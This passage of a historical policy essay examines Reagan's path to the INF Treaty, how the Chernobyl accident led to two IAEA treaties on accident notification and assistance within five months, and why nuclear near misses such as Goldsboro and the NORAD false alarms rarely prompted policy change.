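Reagan met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, at the White House on 15 February 1983. Shultz, who wanted better relations, had arranged the meeting. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says the war scare "appears to have been an epiphany" for Reagan, and that British intelligence about Operation RYaN shocked him into meeting Dobrynin. But they met three weeks before Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and nine months before the Able Archer exercise, so the exercise cannot have prompted the meeting.

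Britain's main intelligence reports on Able Archer date from March and June 1984, after the January speech, but Reagan's diary for 18 November shows that he was already thinking about Soviet fear. He may have picked up warnings from British officials or drawn the conclusion from that autumn's events. The institute also says that a week after the exercise he had Soviet specialists on the National Security Council staff look for ways to open a dialogue. The war scare probably made him more anxious to reassure Moscow and may have affected the tone of the speech, but it was not the source of his desire to talk or his proposal to abolish missiles.

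### A president who already disliked nuclear weapons

There is good evidence that Reagan already wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons before the autumn of 1983. In a radio address in April 1982, he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". When he announced SDI in March 1983, he hoped it would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". That July he drafted a letter to Andropov suggesting that arms reductions could lead to the elimination of all nuclear weapons, but his advisers persuaded him to take the passage out.

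Reagan was an unusual abolitionist. He thought the Soviet Union would agree to reductions only if the United States built more weapons first, and that missile defence would make it safe to give up nuclear weapons. This helps explain how he could order new missiles and talk about abolition in the same year without feeling he had contradicted himself. It also fits Bidgood's finding that presidents' beliefs about arms control change little in office.

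Protest may have made these beliefs more prominent. Knopf argues that Reagan's administration had planned to delay arms talks until it had completed a large weapons modernisation, and that the freeze movement pushed it to negotiate sooner. He also cites evidence that the movement "helped tease out a latent streak of anti-nuclear sentiment" in Reagan. The campaigners never got the freeze, but officials had to develop their own proposals to compete with it. Protest in Western Europe similarly helped produce the zero option, which was partly an attempt to reassure allied voters.

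Reagan also gave the January 1984 speech at the start of an election year, when he had reason to sound less warlike. Public pressure did not stop the missiles from arriving in Europe in November 1983 or persuade him to give up SDI. No agreement followed, either. Andropov did not answer the handwritten letters that Reagan sent after Able Archer, and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, did little to change Soviet policy. The two governments held no talks on limiting nuclear weapons from December 1983 until March 1985.

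### Gorbachev takes the offer

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. He wanted to spend less on the military and thought the SS-20s had been a mistake, because they had led NATO to deploy Pershing IIs that could reach Soviet territory within about ten minutes. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. The Chernobyl disaster that April seems to have strengthened his fear of nuclear war.

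At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed getting rid of all their nuclear weapons within ten years. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine SDI work to laboratories for that period, and Reagan refused. The summit ended without an agreement, although the two had agreed in principle to remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe and to keep only 100 warheads each on such missiles elsewhere.

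In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles depend on SDI. That summer he also agreed to give up the remaining 100 warheads and a class of shorter-range missiles. The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and factories, something Soviet leaders had resisted since 1946.

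The treaty went further than the zero option but kept its central bargain, so it was another success for a ready proposal, although hardly the kind Kingdon had in mind. Perle and his allies in the Pentagon had written the zero option for a different purpose, and some of them had never expected it to become a treaty. When a treaty was close, former president Richard Nixon and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, warned that removing the missiles would weaken NATO. By then American and European leaders had defended the zero option in public for more than five years, and they would have found it very hard to refuse when Gorbachev accepted it.

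Change in the Soviet Union best explains when the treaty was signed, since Reagan had made essentially the same offer to three earlier Soviet leaders. His own dislike of nuclear weapons explains why he welcomed an agreement that some of his supporters opposed. The freeze campaign and European protest deserve credit for getting him to make proposals early. *The Day After* and nuclear winter probably strengthened feelings he already had, but there is little sign that he would have refused Gorbachev's terms without them.

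## How did Chernobyl produce two treaties in five months?

On 26 April 1986, explosions blew the roof off a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. Exactly five months later, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties. One requires governments to warn other countries of an accident whose fallout may cross a border, and the other sets terms for sending emergency help. The IAEA, which is linked to the UN, promotes civil nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. It had published guidelines on both subjects before the accident, and diplomats turned them into treaties over the summer.

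### The accident and the silence

The operators were testing whether a turbine slowing down after a blackout could power the cooling pumps. They ran the reactor at low power, where its design made it unstable, and had withdrawn nearly all the control rods, which slow the chain reaction. When they put the rods back in, a design fault briefly sped up the reaction instead, and the power surged. Chernobyl had no heavy containment building like the one at Three Mile Island, and a fire carried radioactive material into the air for more than a week. By September, 31 workers and firemen had died. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) puts the area too contaminated to live in at 3,110 square kilometres. Estimates of later cancer deaths range from about 4,000 among the most exposed people to tens of thousands across Europe.

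Soviet officials evacuated Pripyat, the town beside the plant, on 27 April, but told no other government. The next morning radiation alarms went off at a power station in Sweden, and Swedish scientists worked out from the wind that the source was in the Soviet Union. That evening the Soviet news agency TASS admitted the accident in a few sentences. It then issued a list of nuclear mishaps in the United States, according to The Cipher Brief.

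Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Says the ‘Worst Is Over,’ Blasts West ‘Lies’* reported that he dismissed complaints about the delay and called Western coverage "a mountain of lies". In private, he was more critical of his own officials. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986), by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, records him saying in July that "nothing was ready" when the reactor exploded, including civil defence and the medical services.

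### From Tokyo to Vienna

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 May 1986 | Leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies, meeting in Tokyo, call for a treaty on reporting accidents |
| 14 May | Gorbachev proposes an international regime for nuclear safety |
| 21 May | The IAEA's Board of Governors calls a meeting of government experts to draft two agreements |
| 21 July–15 August | Experts from 62 countries agree on both texts in Vienna |
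| 25–29 August | Soviet specialists explain the accident to foreign experts in Vienna |
| 26 September | A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopts both treaties, and 50 countries sign at once |
| 27 October | The Convention on Early Notification takes effect |
| 26 February 1987 | The Convention on Assistance takes effect |

Several governments pushed for the treaties. Australia proposed both agreements in early May, and West Germany urged the IAEA to hold special meetings. Gorbachev was less specific, writing to Margaret Thatcher at the end of May that the world first needed an early warning system for accidents, but that his government had no "ready recipes" (Gorbachev 1986).

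The Notification Convention took effect so quickly partly because it needed the consent of only three countries, followed by a thirty-day wait. An Argentine delegate found the small number of countries worrying.

### The guidelines

Governments had discussed emergency help for decades without adopting a worldwide treaty. The Nordic countries signed a mutual assistance agreement with the IAEA in 1963, and in 1967 the agency circulated model agreements, as Watanabe recounts in *Multilateral conventions*. In 1981 the United States proposed international arrangements for both warning and assistance. When the IAEA surveyed governments the following year, 44 of the 56 that replied said they might not be able to cope with a major radiation accident alone.

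The agency's board chose to begin with guidelines. A group of experts, including some from the Soviet Union, met in the summer of 1982 and recommended standard terms for emergency help. Their recommendations became the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984), or INFCIRC/310. In May 1984, experts from 19 countries, again including the Soviet Union, wrote a companion text on warning neighbours, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), or INFCIRC/321.

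The IAEA's volume of negotiating documents prints both guidelines next to the working drafts of the treaties. The final treaties clearly resemble the guidelines. The treaty texts appear in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) and its *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

| Subject | Guidelines | Treaty |
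|---|---|---|
| Which accidents to report | A release that might cross or has crossed a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | A release that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" |
| Weather data to send | "meteorological and hydrological conditions, necessary for forecasting the dispersion and dilution of the release" | "meteorological and hydrological conditions, necessary for forecasting the transboundary release of the radioactive materials" |
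| Who directs foreign helpers | "overall control of and responsibility for the assistance should rest with the requesting State" | "overall direction, control, co-ordination and supervision of the assistance shall be the responsibility" of the requesting state |

The guidelines and the conventions share much more than these three provisions. The guidelines listed seven kinds of information to send after an accident, and all seven reappear in the Notification Convention. Both assistance texts also protect helpers from lawsuits and exempt their equipment from customs duties.

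The main change from the existing guidelines was that "should" became "shall". This mattered because the Soviet Union had helped write the guidelines, which recommended telling neighbours "forthwith" about a dangerous release, and then ignored them. The Soviet bloc had also adopted criteria in 1984 for warning members of its economic organisation, yet Poland, a member, discovered the fallout with its own instruments. When reporters asked Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, what difference a treaty would have made in April, he replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation" (*2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents*, Los Angeles Times).

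The Notification Convention was weaker than the INFCIRC/321 guidelines in one respect. The guidelines said a neighbouring country should hear at once if the operator had alerted the local authorities and the plant's emergency planning zone reached across the border. The convention instead lets the government where the accident happens judge whether the release is likely to cross a border and whether it could matter to another country. Dutch and Swiss delegates objected that this left too much to that government's discretion.

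Their objection was a good one. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet investigation, said his government had been slow to announce the accident because it had not understood the scale or realised that fallout would cross the border. It could have given the same excuse if the treaty had been in force that April.

### Why agreement was easy

The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that at the experts' last session, the American delegate recalled his country's 1981 proposal and the two sets of guidelines, and said that until recently governments had not been ready to adopt treaties. His explanation fits the ready-proposals hypothesis well. The guidelines had existed for more than a year before they became law, within months of a disaster. No mass movement had campaigned for them. Delegates often mentioned public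 opinion, but officials and the IAEA's staff, whose working drafts the Australian delegate called "invaluable", wrote the texts.

The experts could also meet through the IAEA, whose members included both superpowers and most countries with reactors. Its board could call a meeting in Vienna within weeks, whereas in 1946 diplomats had needed months just to set up a UN commission on atomic energy.

A country could no longer hope to hide a large radioactive release, because other governments could detect it with instruments and trace it from the wind. A promise to report such a release therefore revealed little that neighbours would not soon find out. It also required no inspections, which had been the main obstacle to a nuclear test ban.

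The treaties also required little of governments. No country had to close or rebuild a reactor, and the Brazilian delegate was pleased that the treaties had no financial implications. Governments could ask others to keep the information they shared confidential. France went further and asserted an implicit right to withhold information that might endanger its national security.

The Soviet Union had the strongest reason to agree, because its silence had angered governments whose trust Gorbachev wanted. Soviet specialists helped repair the damage at the August meeting in Vienna by describing the accident in great detail. At the September session, Hungary's delegate thanked the Soviet government for this openness.

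Governments that depended on nuclear power also wanted to reassure the public about it. The Italian delegate told the other experts that effective international measures would make nuclear energy more acceptable to the public. Japan, which chaired the Tokyo summit, had a similar aim. *Japan downplayed Chernobyl concerns* (Japan Times 2017) describes diplomatic records showing that references to "radiation" and "concerns" were dropped from a draft of the summit's statement. The final version said that the world would use nuclear power ever more widely. In a statement of 5 May (IAEA 1986), the same leaders asked for a reporting treaty that would build on "the relevant IAEA guidelines". For them the treaty was partly issue containment, because it answered the complaint about secrecy without addressing the future of reactors.

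State interests therefore explain much of the result, but not its speed or wording, which are mostly due to the guidelines.

### What the treaties left out

Most of the experts wanted countries to report every nuclear accident, including those involving nuclear weapons. The United States and one other nuclear power refused. Until the day before the final session, the American delegate had instructions to oppose even an implicit reference to weapons. The compromise was Article 3, a single sentence saying that countries "may notify" others of accidents the treaty does not cover. All five declared nuclear powers then promised to report weapons accidents voluntarily. India's delegate complained of "congenital defects" in the texts but did not block them. The treaty does cover military reactors, such as those in submarines, which several delegates saw as an advance.

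Neither treaty requires anyone to run a reactor safely. Blix said the IAEA would consider compulsory minimum standards, but for the time being the agency expanded its voluntary inspections from three a year to a planned 20 by 1988.

Western European governments estimated their losses from Chernobyl at hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly because of contaminated food. The Soviet Union refused to compensate them, arguing that their food restrictions had been unnecessary and that no international mechanism existed to decide who owed what. Luxembourg's delegate pointed out that, under the Assistance Convention, a country that caused an accident could help a neighbour clean up and then charge it for the help.

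Two older treaties made plant operators liable for damage, but the Soviet Union belonged to neither. In 1988 governments adopted a protocol linking the two treaties. Watanabe reported in 1987 that governments saw a treaty on the liability of states themselves as a longer-term possibility, and they have never agreed on one.

### Operators and regulators fill one gap

Plant operators acted on safety before governments did. In May 1989, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow, modelled on the American industry's INPO. WANO sends teams of engineers from other companies to review a plant and reports their findings to the operator in confidence. Soviet and Western operators joined the same organisation while the Cold War was still ending, which would have been hard to arrange through a treaty with inspectors. But because the reports are confidential, the public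 usually cannot tell which plants have done badly.

Countries did not adopt a treaty on safety until 1994. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Western governments were worried about the old Soviet-designed reactors still running in Eastern Europe. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in October 1996, requires its members to have an independent regulator, to review the safety of their plants and to improve them where necessary. If a plant cannot be improved, its government should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible. The convention covers only civil power stations on land and has no inspectors or penalties. Each government writes a report on its own plants, and the others question it at a meeting every three years.

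The binding rules Blix had mentioned in 1986 came eight years later, in a mild form. They required more of governments than a promise to report accidents did, and nobody had a draft text ready when attention peaked.

### The comparison with Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The IAEA responded almost as fast as it had in 1986. Its members held a ministerial conference in June and endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety in September, but the plan created no legal obligations.

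The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, had suggested in June that its experts review one reactor in ten, chosen at random, over three years. Several governments with large nuclear programmes insisted that safety was a national responsibility, and the final plan only encouraged countries to invite reviewers. In late 2013 Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and that older plants move towards the same standard. A conference in February 2015 rejected the amendment, partly because of American opposition, and issued a non-binding declaration with similar aims.

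A ready proposal thus failed when it would have cost money. The comparison is imperfect because the Swiss text came more than two years after the accident, when attention had faded. Japan also had less to make up for abroad than the Soviet Union, because it had reported the accident promptly and most of the fallout blew over the Pacific. But by 2011 the cheap measures were already law, leaving only the compulsory reviews and costly upgrades that governments had avoided in 1986.

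The European Union did adopt binding rules. In 2014 it amended its nuclear safety directive to require experts from other member states to review plants regularly. It already had the directive and institutions that could enforce the changes.

### Votes and phase-outs

Chernobyl had larger effects on some national energy policies than on international law. In November 1987 Italians voted, by majorities of 72 to 81 per cent, to repeal three laws that supported nuclear power. The questions were about technical matters such as payments to towns that accepted a plant, but the government took the results as a verdict on nuclear power itself and closed all its reactors by 1990. In 1990 Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new plants and, on the same day, narrowly rejected a full phase-out. Poland abandoned its partly built first nuclear power station. In West Germany, the Social Democrats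 adopted a phase-out as party policy in August 1986 but could not pass one until they were in government, in 2002.

Other countries had turned against nuclear power earlier. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open a finished plant, and Swedes voted in 1980, after Three Mile Island, for an eventual phase-out.

Ukraine suffered the worst of the accident but still returned to nuclear power. Huge protests in 1989 led to a moratorium on new reactors in 1990. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* explains that the protests were closely tied to anti-Soviet feeling, and that after independence the new country badly needed the electricity. Parliament lifted the moratorium in 1993, and the last working reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000. The Kennan Institute observes that countries close to the site now seem less affected by the memory of the disaster than some farther away.

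### Did Chernobyl stop reactor building?

The economists Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang argue that the accident slowed reactor building around the world. Qian's summary of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (2023), reports that the slowdown came mainly from longer construction delays in democracies and was larger in countries with large fossil fuel reserves. As a result, older and less safe plants stayed in use longer, and coal plants caused more air pollution. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a Marginal Revolution commentary on a later version of the paper, says that fossil fuel companies and coal miners in the United States and Britain used the disaster to lobby against new reactors.

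If this is right, Chernobyl opened a policy window for people who already wanted fewer reactors for commercial reasons. But the link with fossil reserves could also arise because a country with plenty of cheap coal or gas has less need for reactors, and so less reason to continue a project when it becomes unpopular.

American utilities had stopped ordering reactors years before Chernobyl, so *Marginal Revolution* overstates the accident's effect when it says that Chernobyl ended reactor construction in the United States. Worldwide, construction starts had peaked in the mid-1970s. *Scientific American* calls the accident just one factor in the industry's troubles, and GZERO Media (2026) notes that world nuclear capacity kept growing afterwards, but more slowly.

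The econometric evidence is also thin. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a few statistical studies of the question. Chernobyl probably did delay or stop reactors in several democracies, but its effect is hard to separate from those of high costs and slow growth in electricity demand.

### What it did to Gorbachev

Gorbachev (2006) called Chernobyl "perhaps the real cause" of the Soviet collapse and said the accident had made the effects of a nuclear explosion much easier to imagine. He cited experts who thought that a single SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, could contain a hundred Chernobyls.

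Gorbachev also linked the accident to nuclear war at the time. In his speech of 14 May he said it had shown again "what an abyss will open if nuclear war befalls mankind", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning*. He extended a Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests until 6 August, the anniversary of Hiroshima, and offered to meet Reagan in that city to agree on a permanent ban. The offer also gave reporters a subject other than the reactor, so it is weak evidence of what he felt.

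Gorbachev's main policies on nuclear weapons predated the accident. The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing had begun in August 1985. He sent Reagan his plan to abolish nuclear weapons in a letter of 14 January 1986, which American officials dismissed as propaganda but Reagan welcomed (National Security Archive 2016). The plan, much of which came from the Soviet General Staff, already accepted on-site inspection. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, the historian Vladislav Zubok quotes the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who recalled that the new leaders had understood the need for nuclear disarmament from the warnings of leading scientists in the 1980s.

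Chernobyl seems to have made Gorbachev more determined to pursue a policy he had already chosen, much as *The Day After* may have done for Reagan. The accident may also have made Gorbachev less patient with officials who hid bad news. But he did not get the test ban. The United States refused to join the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the month the Assistance Convention took effect.

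## Why did most nuclear near misses never become focusing events?

The Soviet government kept quiet about Chernobyl for two days, but it hid an earlier disaster for more than thirty years. On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a plutonium plant near Kyshtym, in the Ural Mountains, after its cooling system failed. The tank held about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of this fell close to the plant, but about a tenth drifted over farms and villages to the north-east. Officials moved more than 10,000 people away over the next two years, many of them after months of exposure.

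The CIA received reports of the Kyshtym explosion within a few years and also kept quiet. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in London, mentioned it in a magazine article, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story "rubbish". Moscow confirmed the explosion in 1989. It met every part of Birkland's definition except the last, because the public did not learn of it when officials did.

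Near misses are harder to explain because some became public quickly. The table lists six. NORAD is the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks.

| Event | What failed | What stopped it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, North Carolina, 24 January 1961 | A bomber broke up in the air, and its two hydrogen bombs began to arm themselves | In the bomb that came closest, one switch | Of the crash, at once; of official evidence of the danger, in 2013 |
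| Submarine B-59, near Cuba, 27 October 1962 | American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine that had a nuclear torpedo and no contact with Moscow | Other officers, notably Vasily Arkhipov, calmed the captain | 2002 |
| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | Test software put a simulated Soviet attack on live warning screens | Radars and satellites showed no missiles | Within two days |
| NORAD, 3 and 6 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false numbers into reports of missile launches | Radars and satellites showed no missiles | Within days |
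| Soviet warning centre, 26 September 1983 | Satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm | 1990s |
| Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995 | Norway's notice of a scientific launch never reached Russian radar operators | The rocket turned out to be heading away from Russia | The next day |

Nobody knows how close some near misses came to disaster. An officer on the Soviet submarine B-59 said the captain had ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but other Soviet submariners doubted this. President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase during the 1995 Norwegian rocket alarm, but some Russian specialists think he exaggerated the danger.

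The public may not have responded because governments kept the events secret, the events did no visible harm, officials took survival as proof that the safeguards worked, or nobody was ready to use the news.

### What secrecy can explain

Newspapers covered the Goldsboro crash, and the Air Force told reporters there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. The physicist Ralph Lapp wrote in a 1962 book that five of a bomb's six safety devices had failed. His readers could not check this claim, and the government did not help them verify it.

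In a secret 1969 memo, Parker Jones reviewed Lapp's account, correcting several details but agreeing on the main point. Jones was a safety specialist at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers much of the equipment around American warheads. The Los Angeles Times article *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) summarises the memo, which the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained that year. One of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had no effect in the air, and the break-up of the plane disabled two more, which left "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch".

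Secrecy is a good explanation for why Kyshtym, Goldsboro, B-59 and Petrov's alarm never became focusing events. By the time the public could judge them, the policies had changed and, in three of the four cases, the Soviet Union was gone or nearly so. But secrecy cannot explain why so little followed the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

### Two alarms that reached the newspapers

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers sent a simulated attack to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's bombers and long-range missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Officials told reporters that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that the cause was software under test, which had somehow reached the live displays. NORAD could not reproduce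 the fault.

Some of the story remained secret. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that a night-time caller told Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. A correction arrived a minute before Brzezinski planned to phone President Carter. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because the November alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time.

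The November alarm had many features of a focusing event. The *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* covered it. Senator Gary Hart of Colorado visited NORAD and asked why it was running tests on the warning computer. His briefers said they had asked for a separate one and been refused the money. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Pentagon drafted the American reply, which called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply insulting. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

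In March 1980 NORAD's commander assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of the earlier false alert. Three more false alerts followed in May and June. In the June alarms, a 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros in routine messages to twos, so reports of no missiles became reports of 2, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines.

NORAD then got its separate test computer. Its officers, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command kept an open telephone conference to compare what they saw. NORAD's commander had to judge that an attack was under way before anyone went beyond precautions. Hart and Senator Barry Goldwater wrote a report on the alarms. But the United States kept its missiles ready to launch within minutes and retained the option of launching them before Soviet warheads arrived.

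Other news partly explains this. Iranian students had seized the American embassy in Tehran five days before the November alarm, and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of December. Still, reporters and senators did notice the alarms, and they mostly asked for better equipment.

### Plutonium in Spain and Greenland

In the 1960s Strategic Air Command kept some bombers in the air at all times with hydrogen bombs aboard, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. On 17 January 1966 one of these bombers collided with a tanker plane over Palomares, a village in southern Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off on impact with the ground and scattered plutonium over fields. Another bomb fell into the sea, and the Navy took about eighty days to recover it, with reporters watching. The Americans shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil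 to South Carolina. Spain banned flights with nuclear weapons over its territory.

On 21 January 1968 another bomber crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland. The explosives in its four bombs spread plutonium across the ice. Greenland belonged to Denmark, which did not allow nuclear weapons on its soil and was two days from an election. Strategic Air Command almost immediately stopped carrying nuclear weapons on these flights. Arms Control Wonk (2013) notes that this was seven years after Goldsboro.

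Neither crash came as close to a nuclear explosion as Goldsboro had, so contamination seems to have mattered more than the size of the danger. But the two later crashes also happened abroad, and Spain and Denmark, unlike North Carolina, could forbid the flights or make them diplomatically difficult. Missiles and warning radars had also reduced the need for bombers in the air. In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had proposed ending the flights for that reason and to save money, but Strategic Air Command objected and kept a reduced number. The Thule crash settled the dispute in favor of McNamara's existing proposal.

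Sputnik changed American policy without hurting anyone, but it was a rival's success. A computer fault at NORAD revealed no new enemy and caused no visible damage.

### How people judge a lucky escape

Psychologists have tested how people react when chance prevents a disaster. In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read about the manager's decisions and learned that the mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, but rated the one whose mission failed differently.

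In a second set of studies, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily think failure was less likely. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association and the estimate of probability comes from applying rules, so one can change without the other.

*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found much the same with natural hazards. People who had escaped flood damage by chance chose less flood insurance, and those who had escaped a hurricane were less willing to evacuate. According to Newswise, professional risk experts made the same choices as the general public.

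The effect of a near miss depends on how it is described. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, remembered as disasters avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, remembered as disasters that almost happened. Only resilient near misses reassure people. In a later hurricane experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told some participants about an earlier near miss that caused no damage. These participants took fewer precautions than those who had heard nothing or had heard about a near miss with obvious harm. Hearing about the harmless near miss had made them more optimistic in general.

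Evidence from real storms is weaker. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (2024), de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues interviewed 871 people in Florida as the storm approached in 2019, and 255 of them again months after it had missed. They worried less about floods the second time. But worry would fall after any threat had passed, and without interviews from before the storm threatened Florida, it is impossible to tell whether worry fell below its usual level. A 1998 study of two hurricanes in South Carolina found that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had little effect on decisions about the second.

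Officials described the NORAD alarms much as the experiments would predict. A memorandum to Carter about the November alarm, in a National Security Archive collection, attributed the concern to "those unfamiliar with the technical and procedural safeguards". After a Soviet missile test in March 1980 briefly appeared to threaten an area that included Alaska and the tip of Oregon, a White House note, also in the Archive's files, reported that procedures had "worked well". That June, Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that another false alert was possible but said there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Like some participants in the experiments, Brown accepted that the fault might recur and felt safe anyway. He also had a political reason to sound confident, so psychology is probably only part of the explanation.

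### Sound control or luck?

Brown could point to evidence that the safeguards had worked as intended. In each alarm, people checked the warning against other instruments and found no sign of an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that officers doubted the 1979 warning from the start, partly because tensions with the Soviet Union were low.

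The political scientist Scott Sagan argues, by contrast, that if a false alarm had coincided with a crisis or a real Soviet missile test, the same officers might have sent bombers up or done something worse. Sagan treats the alarms as normal accidents, the kind of failure that any complicated and tightly connected system will sometimes produce. He thinks officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting that the system was badly designed.

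Coming through the six events in the table unharmed is only weak evidence that the system was safe. If each event had carried a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion or a war, the chance of avoiding both in all six would have been about 94 per cent. At a 10 per cent risk each, it would still have been 53 per cent. The safer system therefore makes this outcome less than twice as likely.

Benoît Pelopidas argues that his fellow scholars of nuclear politics have neglected luck because they prefer to believe that governments can manage nuclear risks. Kalanyos (2025) reviews this debate in *What Luck Has to Do With It* and defines nuclear luck as an escape that the safety system did not plan for. On this view, luck differs from risk because nobody can calculate it. Kalanyos criticises Sagan, who gives luck some credit in the Cuban missile crisis but lists many other causes. McNamara denied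 for years that luck had mattered in the crisis, but later decided that it had.

Refusing to put numbers on luck makes the idea hard to test, and Sagan's mixed account fits the cases better. Goldsboro is the clearest example. Engineers had installed the switch to prevent an accidental explosion, and in one bomb it did. History News Network's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* reports that both bombs had been set to "safe", but the crash turned the other bomb's switch to "armed". The impact had also damaged that switch, so the protection in that bomb came partly from luck.

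Kalanyos suggests that leaders who feel they have been lucky may become more cautious and more willing to cooperate. That would be the vulnerable kind of near miss. For this to happen, leaders must know what happened and see it as luck, but in 1979 and 1980 their advisers told them the outcome was due to good procedure.

### Who was ready to use the news?

American arms controllers had plenty of organisations in 1979, but they were trying to get the Senate to approve SALT II, a treaty limiting the number of long-range missiles and bombers. Neither that treaty nor the freeze Forsberg proposed the next year would have made a false alarm less dangerous, because a single missile launched by mistake could start a war.

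The more relevant proposal was to stop planning to launch missiles on the strength of a warning. Its best-placed supporter was Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant in the White House, who had taken a call at four in the morning on 3 October 1979 about a missile that did not exist. That autumn he argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to justify a quick launch, and that the American missiles would only hit empty Soviet silos. His memorandum stayed secret until National Security Archive (2019) released it, so the people who might have campaigned for the proposal could not read his argument at the time.

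By the time of the Norwegian rocket in 1995, advocates were better prepared. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, had published a book on accidental nuclear war in 1993, and in 1997 he and the former senator Sam Nunn used the rocket to argue for taking missiles off high alert. In 1998 Presidents Yeltsin and Clinton agreed to share warning data, and in 2000 the two governments agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow. It never opened, and the missiles stayed on alert. This case suggests that a lack of preparation was not the only obstacle. The event was public and advocates had an argument ready, but they had no damage to point to.

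### Locks, messages and safer bombs

Some dangers led to changes without any public pressure. In 1958 Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, suggested putting coded locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. A group from Congress toured NATO bases in Europe in late 1960 and was alarmed to find American bombs on allied planes with very little to stop someone from taking them. An October 1961 Sandia report, now in a National Security Archive collection, described the risks of weapons on high alert, including equipment failure, human error and deliberate misuse. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. Specialists had found the problem and designed the solution, and they needed to persuade only a few officials.

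Diplomats also made quiet progress. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to improve their safeguards against accidents. Each promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to a nuclear explosion, or about unidentified objects on its warning screens if they could create a risk of war. In NTI's *Ask the Experts*, a former American intelligence official lists the agreement among those that followed the Cuban missile crisis. But it came nine years after the crisis and grew directly out of the talks on limiting missiles, where it was one of the easier subjects.

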